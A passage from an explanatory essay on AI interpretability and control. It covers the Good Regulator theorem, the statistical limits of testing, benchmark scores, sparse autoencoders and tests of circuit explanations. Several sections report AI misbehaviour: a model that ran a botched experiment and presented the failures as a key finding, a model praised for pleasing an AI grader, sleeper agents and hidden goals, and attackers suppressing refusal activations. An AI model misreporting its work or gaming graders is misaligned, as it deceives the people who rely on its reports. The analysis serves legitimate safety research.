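The theorem concerns a system in some state *s*, which occurs with a fixed probability *p*(*s*). A regulator responds with an action *r*, chosen with probability *p*(*r* | *s*). The state and the action together determine an outcome *z* = ψ(*r*, *s*). Conant and Ashby call the regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which means minimising their entropy:

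*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*)

They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state with the same action, so that *r* = *h*(*s*) for some function *h*. Suppose that, in one state, a regulator sometimes acts in a way that leads to outcome A and sometimes in a way that leads to B. It could reduce the entropy by always choosing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. An optimal regulator's possible actions in any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. (To keep the proof short, Conant and Ashby assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.)

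"Model" here means only the function *h*, which can be very simple, as it is in a thermostat. Suppose a room is cold half the time and warm half the time.

| Room | Heater | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | On | Comfortable |
| Cold | Off | Chilly |
| Warm | On | Stuffy |
| Warm | Off | Comfortable |

A thermostat that switched the heater on at random would leave the room comfortable half the time, chilly a quarter of the time and stuffy a quarter of the time, so the entropy of the outcome would be 1.5 bits. A thermostat that turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm keeps the room comfortable every time, which reduces the entropy to zero. Its "model" of the room is the rule *h*(cold) = on, *h*(warm) = off. The rule contains nothing about walls, weather or how heat moves, and the occupant needs to know even less. The theorem concerns only what the regulator does, so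 it doesn't require anyone to understand the system.

The theorem is also weaker than its title. Conant and Ashby accept that regulators that aren't models can be just as successful, though they call them unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth objects that a device that merely copied the system's state would count as a model of it, and that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect information about that state. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues prove in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025) that an observer can interpret every good regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings, but the result also covers a doorstop, whose only "belief" never changes.

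Wentworth found conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. The regulator receives information now, has to store as little of it as possible, and learns only later which of many tasks it faces. To do as well as possible on all of them, it must store something equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has observed. This might suggest that a powerful AI will have a model of the world. It doesn't follow that people need a model of the AI to control it, because the AI's regulator could be a training program that responds to its outputs.

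The original intuition is partly right. A regulator can't respond to a difference it can't detect, and, as Gao argued, a scheming model may differ from an honest one only in its internals. That is a reason to observe more of the model, but a probe could detect the difference without anyone understanding the mechanism behind it.

### How a model refuses and what it should refuse

Conant and Ashby use entropy to measure how constant the outcome is, so a device that kept a house at 5°C all winter would score as well as one that kept it at 20°C. Somebody has to choose the temperature, and Virgo and colleagues make that choice explicit by defining a "good set" of states that the regulator is supposed to maintain. They say that an observer imposes this set on the system, and they don't expect it to be a physical property of the system. An engineer who took the thermostat apart could discover its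 setting, but not whether the setting is right.

Likewise, researchers who had identified every component involved in a language model's refusals, and could predict each refusal, would still have to decide what the model should refuse. One sample question from the test that O'Brien and colleagues used is about which viral vectors are good at carrying genes into cells. Someone developing a gene therapy has a good reason to ask this, but someone with worse intentions might ask it too. O'Brien and colleagues say that they avoided this problem by taking an existing test as their target, and that in real use such boundaries usually leave grey areas for people to exploit. People who write a filter face the same choice as people who study a circuit, so neither understanding a model nor any other technique for changing it is enough for control.

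People with bad aims can also use knowledge of a mechanism. Anyone who knows which activations make a model refuse can try to strengthen or suppress them. Casper and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to a model's internals partly because it makes attacks on the model more effective, which helps auditors find weaknesses. The same access would help a criminal who had a copy of the weights. They therefore suggest precautions such as secure research facilities, or software that lets auditors run analyses without copying the weights.

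### What a passed test leaves open

The case for outside methods depends on testing, because people who don't know why a model behaves well need evidence that it does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs, at a minimum, the ability to query the model. Queries work whatever is inside the system, and the outputs directly show how it would behave in use, which an explanation of a circuit can get wrong.

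But the output shows only how the model behaves on the inputs someone tried. If a model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5% as long as *p* is below roughly 3/*n*. So a model that passes 10,000 tests without a failure might still fail about three times in 10,000. On a service that answers a billion questions a day, that would be 300,000 failures a day. Even this estimate assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Casper and colleagues point out that there are far too many possible inputs to cover, so testers choose the ones they think relevant, which biases the result. Developers who know the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. Tests like these have missed backdoors and jailbreaks, and the sleeper agents show that hidden behaviour can be deliberate.

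A drug trial has the same statistical limits, and doctors accept them because they expect rare failures to be scattered and mostly independent. But a fault in a language model is in every copy, and once one user discovers how to trigger it, others can trigger it too, as often as they like.

Outside tests also reveal little about causes. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot whose developer filters its inputs and outputs. When the chatbot declines a request, an auditor who can only send it messages can't study the filters separately from the model. This matters if someone later runs the model without the filters. Casper and colleagues recommend also giving auditors "outside-the-box" access to the training data, the code, the documentation and the developer's own test results. These can help auditors trace a fault to its source without analyzing circuits, so some of the causes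 that outside tests miss may be in Lillicrap and Kording's recipe.

Researchers need a better explanation of why filtering training data works in some cases and not others. It worked well on biological knowledge, but models trained on data without toxic text have sometimes been easier to trick into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns precise facts from a small set of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on precise knowledge. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that an image generator trained without any unsafe images still produced unsafe pictures 16.6% of the time, and that further training on only safe images raised this to 25.3%. A developer who wants to filter for a new danger needs to know which of these cases it will resemble. O'Brien and colleagues note that researchers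 have hardly studied how knowledge a network never learned differs internally from knowledge that later training has only suppressed. They released their models partly so that interpretability researchers could study this.

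## Understanding and capability scores as measures of progress

Developers who control models from the outside can measure their progress by running tests, but interpretability researchers have nothing comparable. Orgad and colleagues point out that anyone who proposes a new machine learning method has to show a gain on an established benchmark, whereas interpretability lacks clear signals of success. However, capability scores also have problems as measures of progress.

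A measure of progress towards a goal is valid to the extent that it rises when people get closer to the goal and doesn't rise otherwise. It can therefore be valid for one goal and not for another. A bathroom scale tracks weight well but not fitness, since a person can get much fitter without losing weight. The measure also has to suit the range of values being measured. A weighbridge for lorries can't track a person's weight loss, because it shows zero for everyone who steps on it. People also have to know what a reading in the middle of the range means, which is often hard.

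### One model, many scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it (no relation to the Alignment Research Center), tests models in two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup uses features designed by the model's developer, which also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for a single model in September 2026:

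| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in the adapted setup and 70.3% in the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Comparing the models' best scores in each setup, the new model improved on the old one by 7.6 points in the standard setup but only 0.1 points in the adapted one, where there was almost no room left for improvement.

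ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare models from different developers under the same minimal conditions, and the adapted setup to see how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. The adapted score is more useful for judging what a model might do in a finished product. Someone who saw only the standard score would have underestimated GPT-6.2 Astra by about 30 points.

Even a perfect score supports only a limited conclusion. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people to work out a new game, but in the adapted setup GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a milestone but doesn't think the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems.

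Combining many tests into one number, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Capabilities Index, doesn't remove the difficulty. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index, 166 to 164, but lower on software engineering, 164 to 167. A company that used the overall index to choose a model for programming would have picked the weaker one.

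The next versions of the two models roughly tied on the index. Epoch also gave them tasks that its own staff do, and graded the results by hand against its standard for employees. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models in the test met the employee standard on any task.

A month earlier, the previous versions of both models had each scored 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this score does not mean the models were 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements, and a person who handed in such work would have had to redo it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures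 as a key finding about what the models could do. People can also easily mistake a fault in the test setup for a fact about capability.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate how much useful work models can do. Test designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade and often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do rather than what people can do, and developers sometimes train for the test. Epoch's own test is biased in the other direction. The team dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough for Epoch to use the results, so the average leaves out the clearest success.

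Benchmarks can also be badly made, or measure something other than what their names suggest. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in its latest reviews, Epoch passed one benchmark, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others. Mowshowitz mentions a test on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for "alignment", four times the previous best, largely because it asked permission before acting and didn't leak personal data in healthcare and insurance tasks. He thinks the model is "pretty misaligned", partly because it is so good at producing what an AI grader will like.

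### Prediction without explanation

Capability scores can rise without anyone understanding neural networks better, because developers usually improve models by trial and error. They change the data, the size of the network or the learning rule, train a model, and keep the change if the score goes up. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years in much the same way, without knowing about genes.

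The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was pleased with the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, where it described the games in a symbolic shorthand of the kind he had long recommended. But as a scientist, he was disappointed by how little anyone knew about how the system works, which made him less confident about what it could do and what new risks it might bring.

Statisticians had a version of this argument long before language models. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman described nature as a box that turns input variables into an outcome. He wrote that most statisticians assume a formula for what happens inside the box, fit its coefficients to data, and draw conclusions from the coefficients, while a small minority treat the inside as unknown and look for any function that predicts the outcome well on new cases.

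Breiman sided with the minority, as much for the sake of knowledge as for prediction. He argued that if the assumed formula fits nature badly, conclusions drawn from it describe the formula rather than nature. In one of his examples, which used records on 155 hepatitis patients, a standard regression misclassified 17.4% of new cases. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, misclassified 12.3% and picked out different variables as important. Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, but he thought people could still learn more from them than from a readable formula that predicts less well.

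Noam Chomsky made the opposite complaint at an MIT symposium in 2011, criticising researchers who build statistical models of language and count it as success when a model approximates unanalysed data. He thought science should explain why language is as it is. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, replied in an essay whose title borrowed Breiman's phrase. He agreed that accurate prediction is not the goal of science, but considered it evidence that a model has got something right.

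Norvig gives an example of a model's success at prediction refuting a theoretical claim. In 1957 Chomsky argued that no statistical model could distinguish "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" from the same words in reverse, since neither had ever occurred in English. In 2000 Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model on newspaper text, and it assigned the grammatical version a probability about 200,000 times higher. The model didn't explain how people recognise grammar, however.

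Norvig also accepted that nobody can understand a model with billions of parameters by looking at them one by one. He suggested studying where the model succeeds and fails, and how it improves with more data. This is a sensible use of capability scores, and a detailed set can teach people a good deal about a model. However, Breiman wanted a good predictor in order to learn about hepatitis, whereas interpretability researchers want to learn about the predictor itself. Its accuracy is part of what they are trying to explain, so higher accuracy gives them more to explain.

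### Candidate measures of understanding

Measures of understanding exist too, and researchers have used several of them to compare methods. The most common measure for sparse autoencoders is how well they rebuild a model's activations when they may use only a certain number of features at a time. One way to express this is to put the rebuilt activations into the model and see how much worse it predicts text:

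recovered = (*L*₀ − *L*′) / (*L*₀ − *L*)

Here *L* is the model's ordinary loss, *L*′ its loss with the rebuilt activations, and *L*₀ its loss when zeros replace the activations. Suppose these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10. The autoencoder then recovers 7.6/8, or 95%, of the loss. This percentage is high because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. The rise from 2.0 to 2.4 still means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability than it does with its original activations.

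An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well without learning meaningful features. If it had enough features, it could store a separate one for every activation in a dataset. It would then rebuild each activation perfectly from a single feature, but the features would be no easier to understand than the data. Researchers can rule out this extreme case by testing on new text, though the formula still doesn't measure whether a person can understand the features.

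To measure feature quality, Leo Gao proposes that researchers first find an explanation of when a feature is active, such as "code that reads or writes files". They then use only the explanation to predict how active the feature should be on each token, and put the predicted values into the model in place of the real ones. If the explanation is wrong or too vague, the model performs worse. This is a much better test of a label than asking whether it sounds right for the texts on which the feature is most active, though a list of well-labelled features doesn't explain what the model does with them.

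Researchers can measure a circuit's size and faithfulness. Gao sees it as progress that his team's circuits are much smaller than the 2022 indirect-object circuit. Size is easy to count, but the count depends on the unit, since an attention head can be one part or 64 channels. A small circuit is interesting only if it is also faithful, because a circuit with no parts would be the smallest. Researchers test faithfulness by disturbing the rest of the network and checking whether the model still does the task.

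According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, the strongest metrics that Gao and his colleagues can come up with give every existing technique "a score of precisely zero". Gao doesn't see this as an obstacle. He argues that capability researchers have made very fast progress by raising their scores on imperfect measures, even though nobody has a watertight definition of AGI. Interpretability researchers can likewise use weaker metrics and move to stricter ones as their methods improve. He accepts that none of his proposed metrics is watertight, but doesn't think this is what limits progress at present, since existing methods are nowhere near the top of the scale.

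Gao is more worried about incentives. A circuit that passes a stricter test looks much like last year's result, so few people want to write that paper. In capability research, by contrast, a higher score on a harder benchmark impresses people. Gao proposes that the field give more credit for rigour.

Gao is right that a zero on the hardest test is no reason to give up, but researchers can't use that test to choose between methods that all score zero. They have to rely on weaker metrics for that, and the plan depends on whether better scores on those metrics bring anyone closer to passing the strict tests. Gao expects to discover flaws in each metric as methods improve, but scores can also keep rising without anyone knowing what the improvement means.

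A mathematician who commented on Gao's essay raised another difficulty. Researchers might be able to divide all the relevant inputs into small regions and find a correct mechanistic explanation for each, but have no single explanation that holds for all of them. Each circuit would then get a high score on its own region, but the scores wouldn't help anyone work out which explanation applies to a new input. A faithfulness score, like a capability score, measures performance on the inputs and setup that somebody chose.

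### A year of better sparse autoencoders

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping these would turn any activation into a readable list of features. That would have made almost everything else in interpretability easier. The team measured progress by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and by that measure the work went well. The autoencoders still worked on the largest models, and the team found designs that rebuilt activations more accurately with the same number of features.

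The team now thinks it made significant tactical errors. An autoencoder that rebuilt activations perfectly would have been wonderful, but nobody expected one, and the team didn't know how low the error had to be before the features were good enough to use, or what they would be good enough for. Reconstruction error has the same problem as Epoch's 65%, except that Epoch at least knows what 100% would look like in an employee.

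Some of the error came from concepts the autoencoders had missed. When researchers made the autoencoders larger, the new features included some of these concepts. So a lower error meant the list of features contained more of what the model represented, but the score couldn't show whether the missing concepts were important.

The team learned far more from tasks with a definite result. It expected a classifier built from a few meaningful features to depend less on accidents of its training data than a probe on the raw activations, and so to do better on unfamiliar kinds of text. Such classifiers mostly did no better. Attempts to use the features for unlearning, removing particular knowledge from a model, also gave poor results. One later study found that autoencoders helped to detect personal information, though other methods still did better on English-only data.

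These results show that someone who already knows what to look for will usually do better to collect examples of it and train an ordinary probe. They don't show that the autoencoder's features are unreal. A probe on the raw activations can use everything in them, including whatever the autoencoder leaves out, so it could outperform the features even if every label on the list were correct.

Sparse autoencoders proved more useful to researchers who didn't know what to look for. They revealed that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and they helped researchers find a goal that others had hidden in a model. A related tool showed a model planning ahead. To train a probe for any of these, researchers would first have had to suspect it was there. The team concluded that autoencoders are powerful for discovery but had received too much of the field's effort, and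 it made them a lower priority. The team doubts it could have reached that conclusion with any confidence from the reconstruction scores.

### Whether interpretability changed how people build models

Another way to measure understanding is by its effect on other people's work. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) did this for natural language processing, the field that produced language models. They collected every paper from the field's two main conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers these cited and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, most of whom didn't work on interpretability.

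A random paper on interpretability and analysis from the 2023 conferences had more citations than a random paper on machine translation 57.1% of the time. Most of the citations to interpretability and analysis papers came from other subfields. Of the respondents who worked on something else, 60% got research ideas from interpretability and 65% said it had changed how they thought about what models can and can't do.

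There is much less evidence that interpretability has affected how people build models. Most respondents thought that progress over the previous five years would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. Thirty-one percent considered it unimportant for engineering large language models, the highest figure for any of the five areas in the survey. Mosbach and colleagues also read several hundred papers by hand and found many new methods based on interpretability findings. These methods often dealt with bias or reasoning, and less often with training or architecture. The most influential papers from other subfields cited interpretability work without depending on it. In 2026, Orgad and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, described interpretability's impact as mainly conceptual.

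Mosbach and colleagues counted any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of language models, including studies that look only at behaviour, so their results are weak evidence about circuits or sparse autoencoders in particular. People who value interpretability were probably more likely to answer the survey. But respondents who worked on interpretability or used it often gave it less credit for progress than the rest did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may know the field better, or may be judging it by its average paper while outsiders read only the famous ones.

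Citations also don't show whether an idea is true or just popular. If 65% of outsiders changed their minds about what models can do, some may have adopted a less accurate view.

### Recognising progress before it is useful

An idea about networks can be right before anybody finds a use for it. Geva's 2021 proposal that MLP layers work like a memory came a year before Meng's method for editing facts, but researchers could test it without waiting for that method. If a neuron in an MLP layer responds to a pattern, the texts that activate it most should have something in common that a reader can recognise.

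Such a prediction counts for more if people without the idea would have predicted the opposite. Anyone who had only seen Gao's sparse model close brackets on short lists would have expected it to manage long ones, but the researchers who had traced the circuit correctly predicted that it would fail. This showed that they had learned something, whether or not bracket-counting has a practical use. ARC Prize's mistaken guess about how many moves a model would need was informative for the same reason, although it was based on observing behaviour rather than internals.

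Checks like these can't show that an idea will ever be useful. The account of clock arithmetic does well on them, although adding hours doesn't require a neural network. But they can show early on that a line of research isn't producing the knowledge its researchers hoped for. For example, Nanda's team could probably have tested its classifiers on unfamiliar text early in 2024, using the autoencoders it already had.

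## Tests of whether an explanation of a network is true

A surprising prediction that comes true is strong evidence for an explanation. Researchers often have only weaker evidence, though occasionally they have stronger evidence. The table lists six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| A label that sounds right | Almost nothing |
| A probe that can read a property from the activations | That the activations lack the information |
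| An effect from ablating or patching a part | That the part makes no difference to the output |
| A circuit that is both necessary and sufficient | That the main work happens elsewhere, on the inputs tested |
| Correct forecasts for new inputs and new interventions | That the explanation only fits the data that suggested it |
| A proved bound on behaviour | That the model does worse than the bound on any set of inputs the proof covers |

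### Two networks that compute absolute values

A network small enough to work through by hand shows how these tests differ. It has one input, *x*, and two units. Both units use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*), *h*₂ = ReLU(−*x*), output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

This two-ReLU network always outputs the absolute value of *x*. For example, if *x* is 3, *h*₁ is 3 and *h*₂ is 0, so the output is 3. If *x* is −2, *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ is 2, so the output is 2.

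Another network has a single ReLU unit and a direct connection from the input:

output = 2 · ReLU(*x*) − *x*

The one-ReLU network computes 6 − 3 = 3 for an input of 3, and 0 + 2 = 2 for an input of −2. It gives the same output as the other network for every input, so no black-box test can distinguish them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation "behaviourally faithful" if it gives the same outputs as the model. A correct explanation of either network is therefore behaviourally faithful to both, even though it is wrong about the steps inside the other.

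Suppose a researcher labels the unit ReLU(*x*) "the positive part of *x*". To grade the label, someone else (usually a language model) uses it to guess the unit's activation on each input, without seeing the real activations. The grade is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. On the inputs −2, 1 and 3, the unit's activations are 0, 1 and 3. The label "the positive part of *x*" leads to exactly those guesses, so its grade is 1. A vaguer label such as "*x* is positive" might lead to guesses of 0, 1 and 1, for a grade of about 0.76.

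Simulating activations in this way catches labels that are wrong or vague about when a unit is active, but it can't show what the network does with the unit. ReLU(*x*) has the same activations in both networks, so the label gets a perfect score in both. Gao's stricter version, which replaces the model's real activations with the guesses, wouldn't help here, because perfect guesses leave both networks' outputs unchanged.

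Probes have a different weakness. They can detect information in the activations that the output doesn't depend on. In the two-ReLU network, *h*₁ − *h*₂ equals *x*, so a simple probe can read off whether the input was positive or negative. But swapping the values of *h*₁ and *h*₂ reverses the sign that the probe reads without changing the output.

Ablation distinguishes the two networks. If a researcher sets ReLU(*x*) to zero when *x* is 3, the two-ReLU network outputs 0 and the one-ReLU network outputs −3.

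### Three ways to remove a unit

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the removed activation. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether *h*₂ matters in the two-ReLU network when *x* is 3. Setting *h*₂ to zero doesn't change the output, because *h*₂ is already zero. Replacing it with its average over the inputs −2 and 3, which is 1, gives an output of 4. Patching in its value from the run on −2 gives an output of 5.

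A researcher who used only zeros would conclude that *h*₂ is irrelevant. Zero is a popular choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues for patching in activations from randomly chosen inputs. People who say that a part doesn't matter usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the model never uses its activations. An activation from a random input tests this claim more directly because it is typical for that part but doesn't depend on the current input.

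The patched output of 5 is also a small test of an explanation. If the network adds its two units, the patched run should give 3 + 2 = 5. The explanation that the network outputs the larger unit also fits every possible input, since one of the units is always zero without patching, but it predicts 3 for the patched run, so the patch refutes it.

A defender of the rival explanation could object that the test was unfair, because no input makes both units positive, so the patch put the network in a state it never reaches by itself. Either explanation is adequate for someone who only wants to know how the network handles ordinary inputs. The difference matters when people plan to alter the activations, as they do in steering.

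### Circuits that are necessary and sufficient

A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when researchers ablate everything else. Both properties depend on the inputs. In the two-ReLU network, *h*₁ is necessary and sufficient for every positive input, so someone who tested only those inputs would miss half of the network.

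For circuits in language models, both properties are matters of degree. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Researchers often measure sufficiency with a score called circuit faithfulness, which has the same form as the recovered-loss score for sparse autoencoders:

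faithfulness = (L_ablated − L_circuit) / (L_ablated − L_full)

A circuit's faithfulness is (L_ablated − L_circuit) / (L_ablated − L_full). L_full is the loss of the intact model, L_circuit is the loss when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, and L_ablated is the baseline loss when they ablate the circuit as well. If these losses are 2.0, 2.8 and 6.0 respectively, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.2/4.0, or 0.8.

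Now suppose a harsher ablation raises the baseline loss to 10.0 while the other two losses stay the same. The same circuit scores 7.2/8.0, or 0.9, although its loss is still 0.8 above the full model's. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) follows earlier work in calling a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the performance. This circuit would meet that threshold only with the higher baseline. Researchers therefore need to report the baseline with the score, or readers can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better circuit or a harsher ablation.

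In practice, a different ablation usually changes the circuit's loss as well as the baseline. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the 2022 circuit for identifying indirect objects. Its discoverers had found that it recovered 87% of GPT-2's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated connections or whole attention heads, patched in activations or averages, and ablated at every position in the sentence or only selected ones. Depending on the combination, the same circuit scored from below 0% to above 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging also gave a much higher score than averaging first. Some sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many of the sentences.

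In the one-ReLU network, a score can fall outside the range from 0 to 100%. When *x* is 3, the ReLU part alone outputs 6, which is 200% of the correct answer, and the direct connection alone outputs −3, or −100%. The two parts push the output in opposite directions, just as some attention heads in GPT-2 push against the correct name. The MIB benchmark deals with this by giving circuits two scores, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains. One score rewards parts that help the model do the task. The other penalises any departure from the model's behaviour, even an improvement, and better suits people who want to explain the model's full algorithm.

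Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They studied a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same whatever the text. The connection seems unnecessary if researchers patch in its value from another text, which changes nothing, but essential if they set it to zero, which removes the position information. Both results are correct, because the two ablations test different things. Similarly, Miller and colleagues recommend ablating with zeros if the indirect-object circuit is meant to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and with averages if it is meant to include only the part that determines which name.

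A faithful circuit may not be the one the intact model relies on. Other parts of the model may compensate when the circuit is removed, so *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) measures the effect of removal separately. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit did better than all 100 of its random sets. This rules out luck, but the test is easy to pass. A circuit can also contain more connections than it needs. For two of the published circuits examined in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, removing 20% of the connections made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

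### Predicting which changes will leave behaviour alone

Finding the right circuit doesn't show what each part of it does. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests claims about what the parts do. Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher thinks that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, a later part combines the two answers, and part C doesn't matter. If the researcher is right, then when the network runs on (5, 6, 7), replacing A's activation with the one from (8, 0, 4) shouldn't change the output, because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. Replacing C's activation with one from any other input shouldn't change the output either.

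Causal scrubbing simultaneously makes all the swaps that the explanation permits. It starts at the output and works back towards the input. For each part that supposedly represents something, it picks a random input that matches the original in that respect, and for each part that supposedly doesn't matter, it picks any input at random. If the explanation is right, the model should do about as well as before. In the two-ReLU network, the claim that *h*₂ doesn't matter would permit the swap that turned an output of 3 into 5, and the error would count against the claim.

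Redwood Research tried causal scrubbing on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Their explanation named three attention heads and described what each one checked. The scrubbed model kept 88% of its performance when the explanation included details of how two of the heads worked, 84% when it included details of the third head instead, and 72% when it included both sets of details. More specific explanations have more chances to fail because they permit more swaps, which here involved up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

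The team also tested the standard account of induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences. On text where these heads should often help, the account recovered only 35% of the performance. The researchers then expanded the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive information by several other routes, which raised the figure to 86%. Earlier ablation tests had given good evidence that the heads matter, but not that the standard account was complete.

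A false explanation can pass causal scrubbing. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part of the network represents. The test can also score a partial explanation too highly. Suppose a model uses a shortcut that sometimes fails, and other parts of the model suppress the shortcut. An explanation that leaves out those parts can make the shortcut seem to account for more of the model's performance than it does.

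The percentages are also hard to interpret. One of the researchers wrote a few months later, "I don't really know what those numbers mean," and wondered whether an explanation that recovers half of the performance is mostly right or basically useless. This researcher wanted to test explanations by seeing whether people could use them, for example to construct inputs that fool the model. The team stopped working on interpretability soon afterwards, partly because explanations did so badly on its own test. That decision may have discouraged other researchers from using the test, though it doesn't show that the test is bad.

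### Predicting how behaviour will change

Causal scrubbing checks that certain swaps do not change the model's behaviour. In an interchange intervention, researchers make a swap that should change the output and check whether it changes as their explanation predicts. The patch that produced 5 was an example of this.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds a general theory of explanation on such swaps. A researcher proposes an algorithm that people can follow and matches each of its variables to a group of neurons. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network and compares the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the outputs match. Black-box testing is a special case in which every swapped-in value comes from the input the network is already processing, so the swaps change nothing and the score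 is how often the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

Their main example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and then checks whether the two results agree.

| Input | Left pair | Right pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Triangle, triangle: match | Triangle, square: no match | False |
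| Source of the swap | Square, triangle: no match | Triangle, triangle: match | False |
| Original, with the left result from the source | No match | No match | True |

The answer is "false" for both inputs, but the algorithm predicts "true" after the swap. A researcher with the wrong explanation would be unlikely to expect this. With three shapes, there are 81 possible inputs. These allow 6,561 swaps for each of the two intermediate results and 531,441 swaps that replace both. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm and confirmed that its output matched the algorithm's prediction for every swap.

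When a network learns the task from examples instead, inspecting its weights doesn't reveal whether it uses this algorithm. The researchers could still find the algorithm in such a network by searching for a rotation of the activations that aligned them with the algorithm's variables.

If the algorithm and the network agree on every swap, Geiger and colleagues call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. It leaves out detail but is accurate about what it includes. For large models, researchers usually aim for an approximate abstraction, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the proportion of successful swaps as a measure of how close the approximation is. This makes partial success easier to interpret than a percentage from causal scrubbing, because researchers can examine the failed swaps to see what the algorithm got wrong.

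The test's weakness is that researchers must first propose an algorithm and say where to look for it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers who test the wrong proposals may miss a structure that is there. Several different algorithms may also pass the same swaps, so a success may not identify a single algorithm.

These tests are most convincing when researchers hold back some interventions until the explanation is finished. Erramilli (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Tomography* to test forecasts of effect sizes. The simplest forecast is that changing several parts together has an effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. After some calibration, a forecast of this kind accounted for 98.3% of the variation in how interventions not used for fitting affected refusals by the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. Adding terms for pairs of parts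 did not detectably improve the forecast. In GPT-2's indirect-object task, simple addition was not enough, because some attention heads take over when others fail. The most useful extra term described how the heads that support the right name interact with those that oppose it.

A forecast like Erramilli's shows that the map does more than fit the measurements used to build it. But it covers only how much each part matters, so even a perfect forecast would not show what the parts represent. Gao and colleagues' forecast about brackets is better evidence on that point because it followed from an account of what the model was computing.

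### Shorter proofs from better explanations

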